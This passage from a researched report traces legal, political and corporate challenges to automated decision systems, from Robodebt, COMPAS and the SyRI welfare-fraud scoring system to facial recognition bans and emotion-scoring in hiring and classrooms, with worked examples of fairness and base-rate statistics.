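The government's handling of the test cases delayed a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid first sued in February 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, whose alleged debt was A$3,725.04. Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87 within a week, and later to nothing. The government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Amato's case, filed in June, kept the issue before the court. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the method were unlawful. On 19 November staff received an internal email, reported by Pro Bono Australia, with instructions to stop raising debts from averages alone. On 27 November the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that Centrelink had no valid basis for demanding the money from Amato.

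The timing and documents support litigation as the main cause here. Three years of criticism had led to a pause and some adjustments, but averaging continued. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

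### Formulas that people could not check

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to decide how much home care disabled people received. In Arkansas, from 2016, a nurse assessed each person, and software used about 60 of the answers to assign them to a group with a set number of care hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours a week. Johnson and colleagues recount that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, and that nobody at the state agency could explain an individual cut. A state court invalidated the formula in May 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state replaced it with another assessment tool.

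Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012 and obtained it through the court. The formula was a spreadsheet, and its designers had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to make the budgets arbitrary, in violation of due process. The case took more than four years of work by lawyers and statistical experts, which no single claimant could have afforded.

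A union paid for the teachers' challenge in Houston, Texas. The school district used a statistical model from SAS, a software company, to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores compared with what the model expected. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers the model rated ineffective. SAS kept the calculations secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis was expensive and could change everyone else's.

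The union sued in 2014. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected its claim that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use, because the constitution lets governments use crude tools. The judge allowed its claim that teachers had no fair way to contest a score to go to trial. In October the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. But the school board had failed to renew its contract with SAS in 2016, so the lawsuit may have ended a practice the district was already giving up.

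SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, shows how much a government's secrecy could count against it. A 2014 Dutch law let officials use SyRI to combine up to 17 kinds of data, including records of work, housing, debt and benefits, and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Cities used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government would not reveal the risk model, so outsiders could not measure its error rate. Dutch newspaper reporting in 2019 found that SyRI projects had uncovered no new fraud.

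Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and a union joined them. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody could verify how the system worked or check whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The government did not appeal. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a different law that lets public bodies and companies pool data to fight fraud and crime, and critics call it "Super SyRI".

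### Four days in August 2020

England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to work out how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on the school's results over the previous three years. Pupils received those grades in order of rank. An excellent pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned an A had little chance of getting one. Where a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

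On 13 August, pupils in England learned that the algorithm had set 39% of A-level grades below teachers' estimates. A-levels are the exams that decide most university places. Pupils protested in London and elsewhere, and lawyers threatened to sue. On 17 August, ministers gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August, a week after publishing its results.

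| System | Challenge began | Use ended, or court ruled | Time taken | Main ground or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | January 2012 | March 2016 | Over 4 years | Due process |
| Houston teacher scores | 2014 | October 2017 | Over 3 years | Due process |
| MiDAS automatic findings | April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months | Staff warnings, perhaps the lawsuit |
| Arkansas care hours | 2016 | May 2018 | About 2 years | No proper public notice |
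| SyRI | 2018 | February 2020 | About 2 years | Right to private life |
| Robodebt | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | No legal basis for the debts |
| England's exam grades | August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | Protest |

Robodebt's nine months count only from the first test case, when the dispute was already more than two years old. The exam grades were easier to fight. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Their parents could vote, and their university places depended on a quick answer. Ministers also had a replacement ready, since every school had already submitted its teachers' grades. Robodebt's letters went out separately over several years, and some, like Amato's, never arrived. Each person could easily believe that the mistake was their own.

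### COMPAS stayed in the courts

COMPAS attracted more criticism from researchers than any of these systems and outlasted them. American courts and prisons use it to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016 by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of White defendants low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

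Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race, and that its scores did. It correctly reported that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, and its critics' figures were also correct.

Their two tests of fairness usually conflict. Suppose a score labels people in two groups of 1,000, and half of group A but only a fifth of group B will reoffend. In the first two columns, the score satisfies Northpointe's test. In the third, it labels more people in group B, so that the share of harmless people it wrongly labels is the same as in group A:

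| | Group A | Group B | Group B, equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *m* the share of reoffenders the score misses, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that are correct. In a group of N people, the correct high-risk labels number p(1 − m)N. There are (1 − v)/v wrong labels for each correct one. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

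f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a score's high-risk labels are right equally often for two groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, the group that reoffends more must have a higher false alarm rate. The exceptions are when the labels are never wrong or the score catches no reoffenders. A vendor could equalise the false alarm rates and keep the labels equally accurate for both groups, but the score would then miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group.

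In Broward County, the reoffending rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Those rates alone would make the Black false alarm rate about 1.6 times the White one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed fewer Black reoffenders. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found, but it does not show that the gap is acceptable. The reoffending rates are also based on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

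Researchers also questioned the accuracy of COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, given a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. So did a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

Courts kept using the score despite both criticisms. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used in the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also said that a score must not be the deciding factor and that judges must receive written warnings about its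 limits, including doubts about how it treats minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Such scores have since spread to other parts of the justice system. The First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the result affects who can earn early release. But in November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The vote kept cash bail, so it was as much a victory for the bail industry as for critics of the scores.

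### Why fair procedure succeeded where accuracy did not

Inaccuracy is seldom illegal in itself. The Houston judge, for example, rejected the teachers' claim about unreliable scores but let their claim about secret ones go forward. Loomis's score also came from a secret formula, but he had a hearing before a judge who could disregard the score. The teachers had no comparable way to contest theirs, and the district planned to dismiss people because of them. COMPAS probably survived because judges used it only as advice and already had to hear the defendant's side. That protection may be weaker than it looks, since a judge may give a high score more weight than they admit.

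A procedural argument is also easier to prove. Critics need little more than the letter the agency sent to show that nobody can contest a score, but to show that the score is inaccurate, they need the model and its results, which the agency holds. Keeping the model secret makes inaccuracy harder to prove but strengthens the procedural argument, as the Dutch government found with SyRI.

Criticism of accuracy does persuade buyers who lose money when a system is wrong. Redden and colleagues found that officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations they studied, more than any other factor. Police departments that paid for useless forecasts fit this pattern. Welfare agencies, by contrast, often gained money from errors, at least until a court made them repay it.

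Procedure and accuracy overlap, however. The Idaho judge found a violation of due process because the formula was unreliable, and Amato won because an annual average was not evidence of what she had earned in a given fortnight. In both cases a legal rule gave inaccuracy a consequence that public criticism had not. The law also limited what the winners got. An agency that loses over procedure can add a notice, a human reviewer or a new formula and carry on, as Arkansas and Michigan did. And constitutional due process in the United States mainly binds governments, so it offers much less to job applicants and patients scored by private companies.

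## Facial recognition meets city bans and company moratoriums, 2018 to 2021

Most people whose faces police software has scanned never find out, whereas the claimants and teachers who beat scoring systems in court knew about the scoring because each had received a debt, a cut in care or a bad rating. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2016 that American police networks held the faces of at least 117 million people. Few of those people had an injury to sue over, so academics and campaign groups led the opposition, focusing first on city councils and the companies selling the software.

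### From a face to a match

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how facial recognition software produces a similarity score. The software first finds a face in the image, and a neural network then turns it into a list of numbers. The network has usually never seen the person before, but it has been trained on many labelled photographs to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same face. The software then compares two lists and gives them a similarity score, on a scale that each vendor defines for itself.

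Real lists often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. A photograph on a police watchlist becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). One common way to score similarity is to multiply the lists position by position and add the results. A passer-by whose face becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another, whose face becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.70, only the first passer-by sets off an alert.

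No threshold separates people perfectly. Ageing, a bad camera angle or poor light can lower the score for two pictures of one person, and strangers sometimes look alike. In this hypothetical example, 10,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist:

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False matches | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
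| 0.60 | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.70 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the software wrongly flags only about one in a thousand of the people who are not on the list. But 10 of its 24 alerts are wrong, because so few of the people walking past are on the list. A vendor could accurately advertise the first figure while a critic accurately quoted the second.

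Manufacturers usually suggest a threshold for a match, but most systems let the buyer change it, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a British ruling on live facial recognition. The judges described a day in December 2017 when police scanned shoppers in Cardiff from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. The number of wanted people it missed is unknown.

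An American dispute in July 2018 concerned the same setting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and got 28 false matches at the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that it advised police to use 99%, though the product did not require them to.

Retrospective searches often use no threshold. Grother and colleagues describe systems that return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search. If the person in the image is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and avoiding a false match depends on the reviewer rejecting every one. Officers have sometimes arrested the top candidate without investigating further, as Guariglia (2025) recounts in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

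### Gender Shades tested a different task

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that did most to publicise racial bias in face software, tested products that guess from one photograph whether a person is male or female, not products that match faces. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their range of skin colour and high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

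| Share of each group whose sex the product got wrong | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Most of the problem was not visible in the overall figures. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but 61% to 72% of the mistakes. The European portraits tended to be sharper, which could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types varied widely. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's mistakes in that group were on darker-skinned women.

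Grother and colleagues objected that many people had cited Buolamwini and Gebru's "Gender Shades" as proof that facial recognition was inaccurate, though the study had tested how well products classified faces by sex. A product could get a woman's sex wrong every time and still identify her reliably, as long as it produced similar lists of numbers from different photographs of her. The objection is right, but it applies more to people who cited the study than to the study itself, because Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work.

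### What NIST found in December 2019

NIST measured errors separately for each group on a far larger scale. Its researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. For each algorithm, they used the same threshold for everyone, as most real systems do.

False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than three. In good-quality immigration photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and eastern Europeans the lowest. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data matter. In American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest false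 match rates, and rates were also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.70, ten innocent people set off alerts. If half the crowd belonged to a group with ten times the false match rate of the other half, about nine of those ten would come from that group. Police would stop members of that group more often even if every officer behaved impartially.

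But some developers, including Idemia and NEC, two established suppliers to governments, submitted search algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies in the business, replied that facial recognition worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. That was fair for the best products, but a police force would benefit only if it had bought one of them, and NIST tested prototypes that were not always for sale. NIST also used no internet photographs or surveillance video, which police often have to work with. Amazon had not submitted its software, so the results did not directly measure Rekognition's accuracy.

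Vendors had little reason to fix the problem. Grother and colleagues observed that developers entering NIST's tests mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall, and NIST planned new reports to push them to equalise false match rates across demographic groups too.

### City bans, 2019 to 2021

Campaigners also objected to facial recognition that worked, so using NIST's results to choose a more accurate system would not have answered all their complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that even without errors the technology could soon track people in real time.

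San Francisco's lawmakers reasoned in a similar way. In their findings, they cited racial injustice and "continuous government monitoring", but not error rates. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that the policy review behind the ban began with a different technology, when a driver, Denise Green, was falsely arrested after a camera misread her number plate.

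San Francisco's Board of Supervisors first approved a ban on city use of facial recognition on 14 May 2019 by eight votes to one, amended it a week later, and passed it finally on 4 June by ten to one. It became law on 14 June without the mayor's signature. The ordinance, in the city's *Administrative Code* (2019), made it unlawful for city departments, including the police, to obtain, keep or use facial recognition, or any information from it. Departments could still buy software that forecasts crime with the board's approval.

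The ban did not cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and the sheriff and district attorney could exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they needed the technology. A department could also use a match that somebody sent it unasked, if it logged the fact. FindLaw pointed out that shops, landlords and other private users could still use face recognition. In December the San Francisco Board of Supervisors also let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition if they did not use that feature, since a ban on possessing the technology would otherwise have covered many ordinary smartphones.

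Somerville, Massachusetts, followed San Francisco with a ban on 27 June 2019, as did Oakland on 16 July and Berkeley on 15 October. The ACLU of Northern California noted that all three were already considering bans when San Francisco voted, so a shared campaign explains the sequence better than imitation does. Berkeley had regulated its departments' purchases of surveillance equipment since 2018, and the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) added the ban to those rules. Boston voted for a ban on 24 June 2020 and Minneapolis on 12 February 2021. Portland, Oregon, went further than any of these cities. Its 9 September 2020 vote also forbade private businesses to use facial recognition in places open to the public.

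Many of these votes ended little or no existing use of facial recognition. San Francisco's police said they had tested it between 2013 and 2017 and were not using it when the board acted. Boston's police were not using it either, and their commissioner told councillors he had no interest in it until it was completely reliable. Such bans are mostly pre-emptive and require a city to give up little, but they bind later police chiefs, as the one in Santa Cruz does. Lincoln Daily News reported in May 2019 that police outside these cities were using the technology more, mainly to search databases of known offenders after a crime.

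### Three companies in four days

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, during the national protests over George Floyd's murder, three of the largest technology companies announced limits on facial recognition.

IBM (2020) told Congress in a letter of 8 June that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. This was the broadest of the three promises because it applied to every customer, not only police, but the phrase "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for a particular client. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a report that IBM would continue to support existing users. CNBC reported at the time that the business had brought in little revenue.

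Amazon announced on 10 June 2020 that police could not use Rekognition for a year, but groups using it to find missing children and trafficking victims could continue. In response, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer for the software, said it would suspend use. Police in Orlando, Florida, had already abandoned a trial in July 2019 because the city lacked the equipment and staff to make it work.

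Microsoft came last, on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Smith added that it was not supplying any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft therefore gave up possible future sales but no existing contract. Smith's pledge did not mention federal agencies or police in other countries.

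None of the three companies has published internal documents that could settle why it acted. Amazon gave no reason for its timing, as Pisani (2020) reported in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, but the order of events offers some evidence. The ACLU (2020) had been campaigning against Amazon's police sales for two years. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji had published an audit of how Rekognition classified people's sex in 2019, and NIST's results had been public for almost six months. Amazon kept selling to police throughout that period and stopped 16 days after Floyd's death.

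The protests best explain the timing, but the research probably shaped the response. A company looking for a way to answer protests against racist policing could pick out facial recognition because researchers had already made it a well-known example of racial bias. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the audits along with years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

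Amazon may also have paused sales because it expected regulation and wanted to help write it. Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would have restricted federal use of facial recognition, including with body-worn cameras. Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write suitable rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*. But Congress passed no such law, and on 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the pause was due to expire, Amazon extended it indefinitely, the ACLU of Washington (2021) reported. Amazon could have resumed sales when the year ended if the prospect of a bill had been its only reason for pausing.

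### Bridges and the South Wales Police

Britain's main retreat from facial recognition resulted from a court case. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. It mounted the cameras on vans or poles, and its watchlists usually held 400 to 800 people. An officer reviewed each alert before colleagues approached anyone. The software immediately deleted the face data of people who did not match anyone on the watchlist.

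Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was on no watchlist, but had been near the cameras on two occasions, once while they scanned a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. With support from the campaign group Liberty, Bridges sued. The High Court dismissed the claim on 4 September 2019. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed the appeal on three of its five grounds:

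- The rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because its authors had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required.

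Bridges lost the argument that mattered most to opponents of the technology, that the police use was disproportionate. The judges held that its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor. They also noted that there was no clear evidence that this software was biased. The force had still broken the law by failing to check for bias, even if a check would have found none.

The other ground that failed concerned a policy document, and the judges did not need to decide it. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called the result a narrow victory. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, and the force did not appeal. Like the agency in Arkansas, the police could write better rules and start again. The ruling did not cover retrospective searches, because Bridges had challenged only the live system.

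### The vendors that stayed

While the large companies withdrew, smaller, more specialised ones kept selling to police. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook and other websites, so an officer could search for people who had never had a police photograph taken. The New York Times revealed its methods in January 2020 and reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. In May 2020, while fighting lawsuits under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview told a court that it would cancel private companies' accounts, which made it more dependent on police. After the large companies' announcements in June, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said Clearview would stay in the market.

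NEC and Idemia also kept police customers, and South Wales Police used NEC's software. Michigan's state police searched photographs with a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, that ran on algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. None of these vendors joined the moratorium.

Smith had warned of this outcome on 11 June, telling The Washington Post that responsible companies would not serve the country or its Black citizens well if they ceded the market to those unwilling to take a stand (Prothom Alo, *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police*). Smith had an interest in saying so, because it put the responsibility on Congress, but the prediction was accurate. Police who lost Rekognition could buy a substitute, possibly a better one, given how well NEC and Idemia had done in NIST's tests.

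All of these vendors faced the same protests and research in June 2020, but some had more to lose than others. Police work was a small part of the business at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which had consumers, employees and investors to worry about. Clearview had almost no other customers, and few members of the public could boycott DataWorks Plus. Public opinion was the main reason for the company retreats, but it worked on vendors that could afford to leave the police market. It also contributed most to the city bans, though it took effect through regulation. Litigation was decisive only in South Wales. There is little sign that police forces gave up facial recognition because it did not help them, which is the clearest difference from crime forecasting.

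Most police users kept their systems and most specialist vendors kept selling, so the market did not collapse. Only the first year of Amazon's moratorium and the halt to live cameras in South Wales could be called pauses. IBM's withdrawal had no end date, and American police continued retrospective searches almost everywhere that lacked a ban. Public anger could also increase demand. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Ton-That told The New York Times that searches on Clearview the next day were 26% above the usual weekday level.

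## Emotion scoring of faces leaves hiring and classrooms, 2019 to 2022

HireVue, a Utah company that runs video job interviews for large employers, stopped scoring applicants' faces in March 2020. This was before the protests over George Floyd's murder, and three months before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of facial recognition. No law required the change. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew software that labelled the emotion on a face, also without an order from a regulator. Most police forces kept facial recognition during these years. A face match is easier to check than an emotion score, and psychologists disagreed about how much a face reveals about a person's feelings.

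### From a facial movement to a score

Emotion software, like facial recognition, first finds a face in an image, but it then measures the face's movements instead of identifying the person. Many systems rely on the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Each movement has a number, such as 4 for a lowered brow, 6 for raised cheeks, and 12 for lip corners pulled up, as in a smile. The catalogue doesn't assign emotions to these movements, so developers add them. One common scheme treats 6 and 12 together as happiness, and a lowered brow with wide, tense eyes and tight lips as anger. Other developers train a neural network on photographs that people have labelled with emotion words, so it learns to reproduce their guesses.

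Emotion-scoring software can misread facial movements before it tries to infer an emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review that became the main scientific case against these products, reports that programs agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing photographs. Accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, which are more like the images from a job applicant's webcam.

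Job applicants using HireVue recorded video answers to a fixed set of questions. The company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video, including intonation and emotions, according to *In re HireVue*, a case file by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. It built a separate model for each employer from data on that employer's top performers, and the model scored new applicants by how closely they resembled those employees. HireVue said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score and language made up the rest.

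Suppose facial expressions count for 20%. One applicant gets 70 for her answers and 40 for her face, and another gets 66 for both:

(0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 40) = 64

(0.8 × 66) + (0.2 × 66) = 66

An applicant who smiled less could rank below one who gave worse answers. She may have smiled less because she was concentrating, or because a medical condition limited the movement of her face. HireVue did not show applicants their scores, so she would not find out that her expression had lowered her rank.

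HireVue's product combined emotion recognition with predictive scoring. The company advertised that it could assess "emotional intelligence", but its models could forecast job performance without identifying any emotion. Evidence that scowls do not reliably mean anger was therefore only part of the case against the product. Employers also needed to know whether any facial movements predicted who would do the job well.

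### Cameras on pupils

Classroom products used similar measurements to judge attention. In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras from the surveillance equipment maker Hikvision that scanned the class every 30 seconds. The software sorted pupils' faces into seven expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral, logged behaviour such as reading or slumping on a desk, and gave teachers a running measure of who was paying attention. The system drew heavy criticism in China, and in September 2019 an education ministry official said the ministry would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools.

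In Hong Kong, Find Solution AI sold 4 Little Trees, a learning program that monitored a child's face through the computer's camera during lessons and homework. It tried to detect happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear, and combined the results with marks and answering times in a report for the teacher. CNN reported in February 2021 that the number of schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year, by the company's count, while the pandemic kept many pupils at home. It cost $10 to $49 per pupil per course.

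The best-known American example was still a prototype. In April 2022, the technology news site Protocol reported that Intel was working with Classroom Technologies, which sells teaching software that runs on Zoom, on a system to tell whether students were bored, distracted or confused. Intel's researchers had trained it on videos labelled by human observers. Observers can agree that a student looks bored when the student is thinking hard, so the software's agreement with their labels is weak evidence that either is right.

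Emotion-scoring software was most attractive in settings where teachers could not easily ask pupils whether they were lost, such as large classes and remote lessons. Teachers in those settings were also least able to notice the software's mistakes.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues published their review in July 2019. The five scientists came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and they drew on more than 1,000 published findings. They set four criteria that a facial movement must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it. For scowling and anger, these are:

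- Reliability: people scowl much more often than chance would predict when they are angry.
- Specificity: they do not also scowl regularly when they feel something else.
- Generalisability: the pattern holds across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: independent evidence shows that the scowling person really is angry.

For reliability and specificity, the reviewers counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They took these thresholds largely from researchers who believe emotions have characteristic expressions, so the test was not designed to undermine that view.

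The results on reliability were weak. A pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. When researchers ask people to pose an emotion, the faces match the expected ones much better, but posing shows what people believe an angry face looks like. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that supposedly signals real happiness. Facing an audience was a better predictor of that smile than how happy the fighter felt.

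The other criteria were harder to assess. Most studies did not report how often people make a given face without feeling the emotion, which is needed to judge specificity. The reviewers found no study that had systematically measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies. Validity is a problem for the whole field, because no bodily measurement identifies anger independently. The skin's electrical conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same in an angry person, so researchers mostly have to ask people what they feel.

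Barrett has given two figures for how often people scowl when angry. She put it at "approximately 25%" in a statement that appeared in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (29 July 2019) and the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and at about 35% in a later opinion article for Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*. The higher figure covers people in urban cultures and also counts partial scowls, which probably explains much of the difference. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found that the average co-occurrence of the six emotions with their expected faces rose from 0.13 to 0.23 when partial expressions were included.

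Neither figure is the chance that a scowling person is angry, which is what a buyer of the software needs to know. That chance also depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. If *a* is the share of people who are angry, *r* the share of angry people who scowl, and *f* the share of other people who scowl, then:

P(angry, given a scowl) = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

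Suppose a camera checks 2,000 faces and 100 of the people are angry. At Barrett's lower rate, 25 of those 100 are scowling. Because studies seldom measure *f*, the table tries four values:

| Share of people who are not angry but scowl | Scowling people who are not angry | Chance a scowl means anger, if 25% of angry people scowl | The same, if 35% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 57% | 65% |
| 5% | 95 | 21% | 27% |
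| 10% | 190 | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 475 | 5% | 7% |

The choice between 25% and 35% matters much less than the unmeasured rate in the first column. In the bottom row, a scowl barely raises the probability that someone is angry above the starting rate of 5%. Interviews and lessons are probably bad places to look for anger, because few people there are angry and many are concentrating.

The result would be different at a complaints desk. If half the customers are angry, and 25% of the angry customers and 5% of the others scowl, then 83% of those who scowl are angry. Software that treats a scowl as anger would still miss three-quarters of the angry customers.

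### The defence of facial expressions

The psychologists Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner rejected the review's pessimism in the same journal. They wrote that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful, even if they do not match six basic emotions one for one. They recommended studying many more emotions and measuring the voice, head and body along with the face. Cowen later gained a commercial interest in the question when he founded Hume AI, which sells software for analysing emotional expression.

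Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded from their pooled studies that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected facial expressions. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) argued from the same data that they do. They calculated that the association between emotions and expected expressions was up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology. They also argued that it would have been stronger still if the analysis had included studies that follow the same person through several emotions.

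Both sides can be right, because they were asking different questions. Across the pooled studies, the correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the expected facial expression averaged 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in the other. That is a respectable result for a theory about people in general, but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular applicant is enthusiastic.

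Later studies used far more data. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found that their facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of the emotion they felt, though individuals differed greatly. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had similar meanings across cultures.

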